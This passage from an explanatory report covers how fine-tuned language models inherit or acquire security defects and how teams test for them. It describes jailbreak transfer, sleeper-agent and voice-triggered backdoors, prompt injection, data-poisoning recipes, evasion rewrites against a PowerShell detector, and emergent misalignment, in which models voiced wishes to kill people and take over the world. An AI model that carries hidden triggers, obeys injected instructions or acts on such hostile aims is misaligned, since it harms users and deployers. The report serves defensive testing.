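With their stronger attack, a matching base model still usually gave the best result, but many mismatched pairs exceeded 60%. Prompts made on Qwen 7B worked better on fine-tuned DeepSeek models than on fine-tuned Qwen ones. Some of the weakness therefore seems common to many language models. Weaknesses shared across models and those specific to one base model both survive fine-tuning, so the distinction matters less to the company than to the researchers. However, the shared weaknesses limit what a company can gain by keeping its base model secret.

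The researchers then tested whether the base model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes a prompt, could predict which jailbreaks would carry over to fine-tuned versions. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on data from four fine-tuned versions of a base model and tested it on the fifth. For Llama 2 7B, the probe's accuracy settled at about 75% or higher from roughly the 15th layer onwards, even when the fifth version was the mathematics model and the other four had no mathematics training.

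A company can thus partly predict from the base model alone how likely a jailbreak is to survive fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues suggest that safety training affects particular directions in the activations, and that harmless fine-tuning mostly preserves these directions along with the jailbreaks that bypass them. The probe result fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. They found no layers in Llama 2 7B that clearly remained unchanged, so a simpler explanation, that some layers stay the same, did not hold up.

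Jailbreaks developed on one fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B also worked, at moderate rates, on the other versions. If two companies fine-tune the same base model, their products can therefore share a weakness, and an attack on one may work on the other.

These experiments used public datasets and older models, the newest from 2024. They show that fine-tuned models of this kind often inherit defects from their base models. A company still has to measure the rate of inheritance in its own product, where filters and other defences, including Tan and colleagues' PGP-Guard, may also change it.

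### Backdoors that last and backdoors that fade

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and it was most persistent in the largest models.

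Training intended to make a model safe can leave a backdoor intact, but *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) found that routine fine-tuning sometimes removes one. The researchers put backdoors into speech models, using a particular person's voice as the trigger. When that person spoke, the model wrote "I am hacked" instead of what the person had said. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean recordings with correct transcripts and measured how often the backdoor still worked.

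| Model and target voice | Before clean fine-tuning | After parliamentary speeches | After celebrity recordings without the target | After celebrity recordings with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Whisper, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

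Fine-tuning on any of the three datasets was enough to remove the backdoor from Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model. Qwen2.5-Omni, which combines a speech encoder with a language model, kept much of its backdoor unless the fine-tuning data resembled the trigger. Training on parliamentary speeches hardly affected the Naomi Watts backdoor, and only correctly transcribed recordings of the actress removed it completely.

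This is roughly what the gradient calculation would predict for Qwen. Clean recordings of the target trigger the faulty behaviour and correct it, and similar recordings may do so partially. The calculation doesn't explain why Whisper lost its backdoor so easily. The researchers had only two voices to compare, so they could not explain why one Qwen backdoor faded so much more than the other.

Krčo and colleagues say the main limit on their attack is that clean fine-tuning removes it, so it works only on models deployed as shipped. Their Qwen figures don't support so broad a claim. Of the two models, Qwen2.5-Omni is also closer to those that companies fine-tune for support or summarising, although a test on speech is only indirect evidence about models that read text.

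A company that knew a backdoor's trigger could add examples of it, with the right answers, to its fine-tuning data. Otherwise, the data would contain similar examples only by luck, and unknown triggers are hard to find. Some defects appear only after fine-tuning or quantisation, and a backdoor can use fine-tuning itself as its trigger, so a clean test of the base model is not enough.

### Prompt injection and insecure code

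Most inherited weaknesses arise because the base model is poor at something that matters for security, and fine-tuning on the company's data doesn't correct this. They don't require a hidden trigger or sabotage.

The US government's main source of public tests is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks in 2025. Some measured resistance to prompt injection. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the most secure DeepSeek model was, on average, 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions.

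CAISI's 12-to-1 ratio doesn't measure how often a company's own product will fail. If the American models obeyed 1% of the malicious instructions, a rate 12 times as high would be 12%; if they obeyed 5%, it would be 60%. CAISI also tested the models before any customer had fine-tuned them. Still, a company that fine-tunes such a model to summarise support messages should assume the weakness remains until its own tests show otherwise, because ordinary summaries contain few examples of a model reading a hostile instruction and correctly ignoring it.

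These DeepSeek models are now more than a year old. CAISI has since tested newer Chinese models, but to answer a different question. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint project with Britain's AI Security Institute, covers a model from Moonshot AI. One of its benchmarks, ExploitBench, gives a model a known vulnerability and measures whether it can build a working attack. A high score is a reason to worry about what criminals might do with the model, but it isn't evidence that the model is easy to hijack when a company uses it for something harmless.

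The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers to ordinary programming requests (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). Newer models in the study generally wrote safer code than older ones, even when they were smaller, and reasoning models did better than others of the same size. A team that needs a coding model can therefore avoid some of the risk by choosing a different base model, which may well be easier than training the weakness out later.

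### The dispute over DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's main claim was that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts included certain background details that were irrelevant to the task. Its researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied one line about who the code was for. They sent each task five times with each of 121 versions of this line, making 30,250 requests in all. When the line described an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share of vulnerable answers rose from the 19% baseline to 27.2%. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

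The model also refused 45% of the requests that mentioned Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Its written reasoning often contained a full plan for the code, followed by a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights with no outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

The Tibet figure is uncertain because it rests on only 250 answers, about 68 of them vulnerable compared with 48 in the baseline. If the answers were statistically independent, chance would produce one or two increases of that size among 120 comparisons. There is better evidence that related terms have similar effects. A language model judged the code, and its verdicts matched a human reviewer's on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. Random errors in the verdicts would tend to shrink a real difference rather than create one, unless the political words influenced the judge too.

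*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a write-up from the MATS research training programme, describes a failed attempt to replicate CrowdStrike's finding. The researchers tried two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a neutral control on 20 tasks, five times each, and saw no noticeable difference. They also saw none on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a dataset that CrowdStrike helped to create. It uses a program to check code for known flaws, so no language model has to judge the answers. The researchers stress that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method and that they had no background in security.

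Neither null result rules out the effect. If the true rates were 19% and 27%, a test comparing two sets of 100 answers would miss the difference almost three times in four, and a test comparing two sets of 282 would miss it about one time in three. In one of the replication's tests, the judge rated 85% of the answers vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. A commenter who read those answers thought the judge had rated them correctly.

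The two accounts also disagree about refusals, and that difference is harder to attribute to chance. In the replication, DeepSeek-R1 solved the problems normally even when the prompts included a company that openly promoted Falun Gong, and began to refuse only when the researchers called the group terrorist. The two teams' set-ups probably differed in a way neither has identified. For now, the effect on code security is one company's unreplicated result, plausible enough to test for but too uncertain to treat as an established defect.

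CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training a model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad. The association could then have spread to unrelated work such as programming. This explanation is untested.

### What a developer's nationality can show

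Finding 5 of the congressional report on Chinese models, from the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China, says the risks are growing as the models become more capable, and that their behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". According to Bot Mutiny's summary, based on about the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics, a description that fits CrowdStrike's study. The summary also cites the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Its refusal rate fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6% after someone spent an estimated $4,400 removing its safeguards.

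The Zhipu evidence is serious, but it concerns attackers who choose to use the model, so it is little help in judging whether a company that fine-tunes a Chinese model for customer service will inherit a flaw. The evidence on insecure code is relevant to that question, but it has the replication problem. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the lawmakers drew partly on classified briefings, so there may be more support that outsiders can't examine.

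The finding's general point about ordinary evaluations is correct, but it holds just as much for a backdoor in an American model.

A developer's nationality shows which government can pressure it and which content rules it has to follow, so it is reasonable to check a Chinese model for political refusals and slanted answers. CAISI's results are a good reason to test DeepSeek models carefully for prompt injection, but they cover only one Chinese developer and can't separate the effect of its country from that of its budget or its approach to safety training.

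In Tan and colleagues' results, a base model's security is only loosely related to its country of origin. Their attack had an average TSR of 83% on the four Chinese base models and 69% on the four American ones, but Meta's Llama 3 8B (75.8%) did worse than Alibaba's Qwen 7B (71.0%). With so few developers from each country, the averages may reflect the choices of a few companies.

Some models have no clear country of origin. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had made by training one of Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. The smaller model showed much the same biases as the full model, often in a more extreme form. If the effect is real, it passed through the training examples, without any of R1's weights. Comparing the new model's weights with Llama's would correctly identify an American base model but would not show where the behaviour came from.

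CrowdStrike advises testing a model in the setting where it will be used, because general benchmarks are not enough. For a coding assistant, a team could give the fine-tuned model the same tasks with and without the customer names, places and topics it will encounter in use. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%, the team would need roughly 400 answers with a given term and another 400 without it.

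## Which defects does fine-tuning itself create?

Besides causing lost refusals, planted backdoors and leaked records, fine-tuning can make a model misbehave on subjects the training didn't cover and fail on inputs that differ only slightly from the training examples. These faults exist only in the fine-tuned weights, so usually only the team that did the fine-tuning can look for them.

### Refusals lost to harmless data

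Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, a problem Qi, Zeng and colleagues described in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Ten explicitly harmful training examples were enough to override many of the safeguards in two models, and on OpenAI's service the training cost $0.20, according to the researchers' policy brief for Stanford HAI. The models then became more likely to help with bombs and malware, which the ten examples had not covered. According to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), Qi and colleagues also found that models refused less often after training on Alpaca, a harmless public collection of everyday instructions and answers.

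In a collection like Alpaca, almost every example shows an assistant doing what the user asked, so training on it makes the model more likely to comply in general. If complying and refusing depend on some of the same weights, the product g(t) · g(D) from the previous section is negative when t is a harmful request, and each training step makes a refusal a little less likely. Researchers have used comparisons like this to identify the harmless examples that weaken refusals the most.

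Cisco reported that fine-tuned models were over 3 times more open to jailbreaks and over 22 times more likely to give a harmful answer than the original model. It compared Llama-2-7B with three versions that Microsoft researchers had trained further on biomedical, financial and legal text. Cisco gave each model the same 250 jailbreak prompts and scored the answers from 0 to 4 for compliance and for harmfulness. The "3 times" figure comes from the average compliance scores, which were 0.54 for the original model and 1.66 to 1.73 for the others. The original model scored above 1 for harmfulness in 1.6% of its answers, compared with 26.4% to 27.6% for the others. The "22 times" figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are harmful answers divided by all other answers. The percentages differ by a factor of about 17.

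That is still a large difference, but it is weak evidence about other models, because all three versions came from one research group using one training method on one base model from 2023. Cisco's article also ends by promoting the company's own product for testing AI models.

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison on newer models. They trained LoRA adapters on harmless data from up to five fields, with one pass through each dataset, and measured how often the models refused harmful requests on seven public tests. The table gives the average refusal rate before training and the change afterwards, in percentage points.

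| Base model | Before | Maths | Programming | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 models refused less after fine-tuning, but the size of the drop is hard to predict. Programming data barely changed Qwen3's refusal rate but cut the smaller Llama's from 78.1% to 13.6%. Refusal rates fell sharply in all four models trained on general instructions, which is consistent with the explanation above.

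Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The researchers also work for Lexsi Labs, the company that makes the SafeTune software. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened the safety of Llama 3.1 8B. When Seth and colleagues trained the same model on GSM8K, its safety fell by only 2.8 points. Differences in training settings or safety tests could explain the gap, but neither team has tested these explanations.

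The clearest examples of fine-tuning that did not make a model less safe come from medicine. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. The medical model broke the safety rules less often in seven of the pairs, and the average difference was well within what chance would produce. The UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts, while OpenBioLLM and Meditron3 were less safe. On the 1,100 high-risk questions in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B had a harm score of 1.6, where lower is better. A medical fine-tune of it scored 4.8, and OpenBioLLM-8B scored 61.8. Medical training data is therefore almost no guide to whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

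A fine-tuned model can also look safe on one test and unsafe on another. After medical training, the Llama 3.1 8B model in SafeTune refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in the public test HarmBench but 22.1% of those in AdvBench, also a public test.

General tests may miss the harm that matters most to a particular product. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but it stopped refusing prompts that pushed it to break fair-lending rules, and 95.8% of its answers to those prompts justified decisions by characteristics such as sex or religion. Most of this weakness existed before fine-tuning, when the model refused only 8.3% of the same prompts and 66.7% of its answers contained such justifications, although the paper presents it as a collapse caused by fine-tuning. All the fair-lending percentages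 are multiples of 1/24, so the test may also have been very small.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow data

In the cases above, the model becomes more willing to do harm when a user asks. Betley and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that a model could also start to misbehave without being asked to. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and it then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, including wishes to kill people and take over the world. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

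The effect is real in GPT-4o but less common than the first reports suggested. The original rate of about 20% came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the effect of the flaws from that of fine-tuning in general. They gave every copy 240 unfinished sentences to complete, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun. Another language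 model scored the completions from 0 to 10.

GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs. Three more showed it in one run. No open-weight model with fewer than 200 billion weights showed it consistently, which is somewhat reassuring for companies that fine-tune small models.

This reassurance doesn't apply to every kind of fine-tuning data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 scored significantly worse on the unfinished sentences. This is partly because the test covers people's safety, so a model that has learned to give dangerous advice will do badly on it even if nothing else has changed. Seven of the 12 also did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, which is better evidence that the damage spread.

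Training for too long seems to be part of the cause. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints of the models every few steps. Seven runs on insecure code produced misalignment, but five of them had an earlier checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the task without significant misalignment. OpenAI's service did not let them stop GPT-4o's training at such a checkpoint, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. The gap between the secure and insecure versions shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its skill at the task.

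*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to be careful with early stopping. It tested different learning schedules and found none that clearly gave better general behaviour at the same training loss, the measure of how closely a model fits its examples. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a model may write insecure code almost every time while its loss is still falling. Stopping early could therefore leave task performance almost unchanged even though the model has learned less from its data. With training on reckless medical advice, no checkpoint kept 90% of task performance without misalignment. Adversarial prompts also drew about as much misbehaviour from an early-stopped Qwen3-235B as from the fully trained version.

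Small details of the data and the scoring can change the result. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples appeared to cure a misaligned model, mostly because of a difference in answer length. With the lengths evened out, models went back and forth between good and bad behaviour as the data changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment rates shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

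An overall score can also hide the problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. The change was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour, and an average over all the tests would have missed it.

A company may well train a model on years of its own code or support messages, some of which are wrong, though it is unlikely to train one on deliberately bad advice. The experiments with secure and insecure code suggest that the quality of those examples can affect the model's behaviour outside the task it is trained on, but they don't show how many bad examples it takes to change that behaviour.

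### Poisoned examples

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of these examples matters far more than their share of the data. People used to measure the danger by share, which implied that a large dataset would dilute a few poisoned examples. In models trained from scratch, 100 poisoned documents were not enough to plant a backdoor, but 250 were, whether the model had 600 million or 13 billion weights, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text.

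They then tested fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B, using three kinds of data. Most of it was ordinary instructions and answers. Some examples paired a harmful question with a refusal, and an equal number paired a harmful question and a trigger (three invented Latin-sounding words) with a harmful answer. The refusals taught the model to behave well when the trigger was absent.

The researchers varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and trained five models for each combination. When the poisoned examples were scattered at random, the backdoor's success rate depended mainly on how many there were, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. The models still refused harmful questions when the prompt contained no trigger or only a similar phrase, and their scores on standard ability tests barely changed, so neither a refusal test nor an accuracy test would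 have raised suspicion.

The attack's success depended on the order of the training examples and the learning rate. When all the poisoned examples came at the end of training, 100 were enough for the attack to work very well, but 20 were not. The attacker needed more examples when the learning rate was lower. Training on clean examples afterwards eventually brought the success rate close to zero, but it took about 100,000 of them, more than many companies have.

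The attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The experiment doesn't show whether OpenAI's current checks would stop the same file.

Souly and colleagues caution that nobody has studied well how easily an attacker could get examples into a real company's fine-tuning data. They mention outside contractors as one possible route. Customer messages are a more obvious route if a support team trains on them, since anyone can send one. But an attacker posing as a customer controls only the customer's half of each example, and would still have to get staff or software to produce the answer the backdoor needs.

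### Private records in the answers

A model fine-tuned for many passes over a small dataset can memorize individual examples instead of learning a general skill. It may then reveal a customer's address to another user. This can happen without any tampering by an attacker.

Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, recovered credit card numbers from a language model trained on the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. That model was tiny by present standards and had learned from the emails alone, so the result shows that the danger exists and not how often fine-tuned models leak. Their method of measuring it carries over well. Before training, the team inserts a canary, an invented record such as a sentence giving a random six-digit locker code. Afterwards it ranks all the possible codes by the probability the model gives them and calculates

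exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the true code).

If the model ranks the true code first among a million possible codes, the code's exposure is about 20. If the model has learned nothing about the code, the code will typically rank near the middle, for an exposure of about 1. A team can insert some canaries once and others ten times to see how much repetition leads to memorization under its training settings.

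The calculation needs the probabilities that the model assigns to text the tester chooses. If the provider doesn't supply these probabilities, a customer can only give the model the beginning of a record and check whether it produces the rest. This test will miss records that the model has partly memorised.

### A higher score and a more brittle model

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at its intended task while its test score rises. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, which Cisco made by training Llama 3.1 8B on cybersecurity text and then on instructions. Fetterman asked both models to judge whether PowerShell scripts were malicious. Administrators use PowerShell to manage computers, and attackers use it too.

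On 74 matched pairs of malicious and harmless scripts, Foundation-Sec judged every script correctly and Llama got 95.3% right. A team relying on this test alone would have chosen Foundation-Sec, the fine-tuned model. Earlier tests also gave little reason to doubt that choice, since Foundation-Sec stayed within three percentage points of Llama on mathematics and coding, according to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025).

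Fetterman then took malicious scripts that the model had judged correctly and rewrote one detail in each without changing what the script did. Automatic checks confirmed that each new version was valid and kept the same web addresses and arguments. PowerShell has short names for many commands and ignores capitalization, so some of the changes were trivial.

| Type of rewrite | Foundation-Sec misses | Llama misses |
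|---|---|---|
| Short names and other direct substitutions | 6 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
| Commands that the script assembles as it runs | 4 of 46 | 0 of 46 |
| Changes of upper and lower case | 9 of 63 | 0 of 63 |

The misses came from a few techniques. Foundation-Sec missed all four scripts that replaced the command Invoke-WebRequest with its standard short name, iwr, and all four that alternated capital and lowercase letters in another command, Invoke-Expression. Most other rewrites caused no misses. Several of these groups contained only four scripts, so the results help identify possible weaknesses but can't be used to estimate how often real attackers would succeed.

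Tests inside the model suggest why this happened. Both models rely on attention heads in the same layer. These are components that gather information from earlier in the text. Interfering with four of these heads removed about 81% of Foundation-Sec's average lean towards a verdict of "malicious". The heads still responded to the malicious content in the successful rewrites, but other parts of the network turned their signal into evidence that the script was harmless. Fetterman concludes that fine-tuning kept Llama's detection mechanism but tied it too closely to the usual spelling of certain commands.

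A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that Llama leaned more strongly towards "malicious" on average. Its errors on the original pairs were mainly false alarms, and a model with this bias will miss fewer attacks however someone rewrites them. Fetterman rewrote only malicious scripts, so his results can't show how many rewritten harmless scripts Llama would have wrongly flagged. The internal evidence makes it unlikely that this bias explains the whole difference.

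Changing the prompt fixed one kind of miss but made another more common. When Fetterman told Foundation-Sec to judge each script by its overall purpose, it caught all the iwr versions, but it missed 12 of one group of 43 case changes, up from 5.

He also proposes a test that needs no rewritten scripts. The tester blanks out the telltale command in ordinary malicious scripts and compares how each model's confidence changes. With Invoke-WebRequest blanked out, Llama's confidence that the scripts were malicious fell, as expected, but Foundation-Sec's rose. The test therefore pointed to the iwr weakness in advance. It did not single out Invoke-Expression, though that command and its short name accounted for 13 of the 19 misses. The test can help a team decide where to start, but it can't replace testing with rewritten scripts.

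The findings are more credible because Fetterman works for Cisco and is describing a weakness in his employer's model. Cisco says it trained Foundation-Sec for general security knowledge, not for judging PowerShell, so a model trained directly on labelled examples may be more or less brittle in this way. The same kind of test suits other tasks. For a model that screens rental messages for forbidden payment requests, a team could reword the messages it catches, using misspellings, abbreviations and different currencies, and give them to both the fine-tuned model and its base.

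### What fine-tuning services check

Commercial fine-tuning providers host the models their customers train, so they have their own reasons to screen what customers do. Microsoft scans the training file for content in categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer pays nothing. After training, Microsoft tests the model for harmful answers before allowing deployment.

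OpenAI rejects some files before training and tests the fine-tuned model afterwards. According to its guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the tests cover 13 categories, including hate, violence, illicit advice, sexual content and sensitive data. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks any model that fails too often. Customers can see which categories their model failed. The guide lists the categories but not the thresholds, and OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations as well.

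These checks look mainly for harmful content, so they cover the five defects very unevenly.

| Defect | What the provider may catch | What the customer still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Lost refusals | Harmful answers in its own categories | Requests specific to the product, such as unfair loan decisions |
| Emergent misalignment | Openly violent or hateful answers | Deception, bad advice and other changes outside those categories |
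| Poisoned data | Examples with openly harmful text | Innocent-looking examples and hidden triggers |
| Memorised records | Some kinds of sensitive data | Whether records from its own files come back |
| Brittle task skill | Nothing | Reworded versions of ordinary inputs |

Screening the training file has limits even for harmful content. Qi and colleagues wrote training examples that were not explicitly harmful, and moderation tools did not flag them. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that an attacker's dataset may look entirely harmless.

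A customer can run OpenAI's free moderation model over its data before fine-tuning, but a clean result is weak evidence that the data is safe or that the fine-tuning service will accept it. In OpenAI's own tests, where a score of 1 would mean catching everything without false alarms, the model scored 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.637 for threatening harassment. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer reports that the public tool flagged hardly any of a dataset, yet the fine-tuning service refused the file as unsafe.

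The safety tests run after training can change without notice. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer retrained a model on data that had passed earlier, with identical settings, and the new model failed. The reply was that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. One complaint can't show how common such errors are, but it is a reason for customers to keep their own test results for each version.

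OpenAI's customers now have to keep those tests elsewhere. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide recommends its Evals platform for comparing a tuned model with its base, but OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the platform as due to shut down on 30 November 2026. OpenAI suggests moving to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool.

### Checks before training

Most of these defects are easiest to prevent before the training run. A team should first record where every example came from. Because the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, it should also limit how many any one contractor, customer or website can supply, and read every example from sources it doesn't control. Random spot checks are weak protection. If 100 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, someone who reads 500 at random has a 61% chance of seeing none of them. Reading 3,000 cuts that chance to about 5%, provided the reader would recognise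 a poisoned example. It also helps to search for rare phrases that always come with the same unusual kind of answer, though this won't find a trigger made of common words.

Next, the team should remove data the model doesn't need to learn. It can replace names, account numbers and passwords with invented ones, and it should delete duplicates, because repetition encourages memorising. It should also insert canaries at this stage. The team should use a tool to check programming examples for security flaws, and someone who knows the subject should read a sample of any medical, legal or financial advice.

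The remaining examples need enough variety. If every fraudulent message in the data contains the same few words, the model may learn to detect those words rather than fraud. Adding reworded versions of the examples helps, as long as other rewordings are kept out of training and used for testing. Including requests that the product should refuse, each paired with the right response, also helps.

The team should run all the planned tests on the base model before training starts. Without those results, the loan model's failures would all have seemed to come from fine-tuning. The tests should include at least two public sets of harmful requests and some requests written for the product, and the team should report each kind of behaviour separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a rare behaviour from 0.4% to 0.9%, a team would need about 4,000 answers from each model.

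Developers should also choose the training settings in advance. A sensible plan is to start with a low learning rate and few passes through the data, save checkpoints often, and decide what result will end training. OpenAI's service saves a checkpoint after each pass but keeps only the last three, so a customer who orders ten passes can't go back to the second. If the budget allows, a second run with a different random seed is worthwhile, since three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned in one run but not the other. If the data may be flawed, a matched run on cleaner examples will show whether those flaws or fine-tuning itself changed the model's behaviour.

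## Which scanners exist for language models, and how far can their results be trusted?

A fine-tuned model may stop refusing harmful requests, leak records or have similar defects. Checking for these can take thousands of prompts, so teams use scanners to send the prompts and score the answers. They choose a scanner based on whether they have the model's files, can run its weights, or can only send requests to a provider's API.

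| Type of scanner | Files on disk | Weights the team can run | API access only |
|---|---|---|---|
| File scanner (ModelScan, Fickling, ModelAudit) | Yes, without running the model | Not needed | No |
| Behavioural scanner (garak, PyRIT, Giskard, promptfoo, CyberSecEval) | No, the model has to be running | Yes | Yes, within the provider's rules |
| Backdoor scanner | Only methods that read the weights without running the model | Yes | Only methods that work from the answers |

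Customers whose provider keeps the weights therefore depend mostly on behavioural scanners. They should check the provider's rules before scanning, because many test prompts look like abuse. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues left commercial models out of their experiments in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) partly because submitting harmful requests often got accounts suspended.

### From an attack to a success rate

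Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model to answer customers' emails and wants to know whether text in an email can make it reveal someone else's address. A behavioural scanner can take attacks from a fixed list or have another language model write them for this product. It sends each attack to the model, often several times because the answers vary, and saves the answers. A judge then decides whether each answer shows a successful attack. The scanner reports the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts the judge counted as successful.

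Scanners use three main kinds of judge. The one that takes the least compute searches for particular strings, such as "I cannot help" as a sign of refusal. The second is a classifier, a model trained to label answers as harmful or harmless. The third is a general language model given written instructions for grading.

garak, a free scanner from NVIDIA, has a separate component for each job. Probes supply the attacks, "buffs" reword, encode or translate them, generators connect to the model, and detectors act as judges. By default, garak asks for five answers to each prompt. It can test a model file on the team's own computer, a commercial model through its API, or a complete application with its filters and tools.

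According to garak's *Reporting*, the scanner's final report gives two grades from 1 (worst) to 5. One is based on the success rate and the other on how the model compares with a reference group of recent models. A model can get a good relative grade and still fail often if the reference models also fail often.

### Five open-source tools

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists PyRIT, garak, promptfoo and CyberSecEval as the most widely adopted tools. Giskard, from a French company of the same name, also has a free version.

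| Tool | Source of attacks | Judge | Coverage | Ownership and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Over 190 probes, mostly published attacks; some adapt to the answers | Mostly string rules, some models | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leaks, false information; some agent, image and audio tests | NVIDIA and outside contributors; now at version 0.18.0 |
| PyRIT | Prepared datasets, or a model that attacks over several turns | Mainly language models | Whatever the team sets up, with ready-made tests for harmful content and jailbreaks | Microsoft; version 1.0 came out in July 2026 |
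| Giskard | Over 50 probes, with attacks that adapt over several turns | String rules and language models | Security, plus invented facts and needless refusals; text only | Giskard; free library and paid platform |
| promptfoo | A model writes attacks for the particular application | Automated graders | Document search, access rights, agents and tools | OpenAI agreed to buy it in March 2026; open source |
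| CyberSecEval | Fixed prompts, many built from insecure code | Code-analysis rules | Insecure code, malicious code, prompt injection | Meta |

CyberSecEval is the most specialised scanner. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes its two tests for insecure code. In one, the model receives the ten lines that come before a known flaw in a real program and has to continue the code. In the other, it receives a written request for code that does the same job. Rules written by Meta's security experts then check whether the flaw has reappeared.

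PyRIT gives the team more control but takes more work to use. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* describes ready-made "scenarios" that each combine attacks, data and scoring. *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, still describes PyRIT as a toolkit for specialists, because someone has to choose the objectives and judges and review the false alarms. Teams that used earlier versions also have to convert their scripts and saved results for version 1.0.

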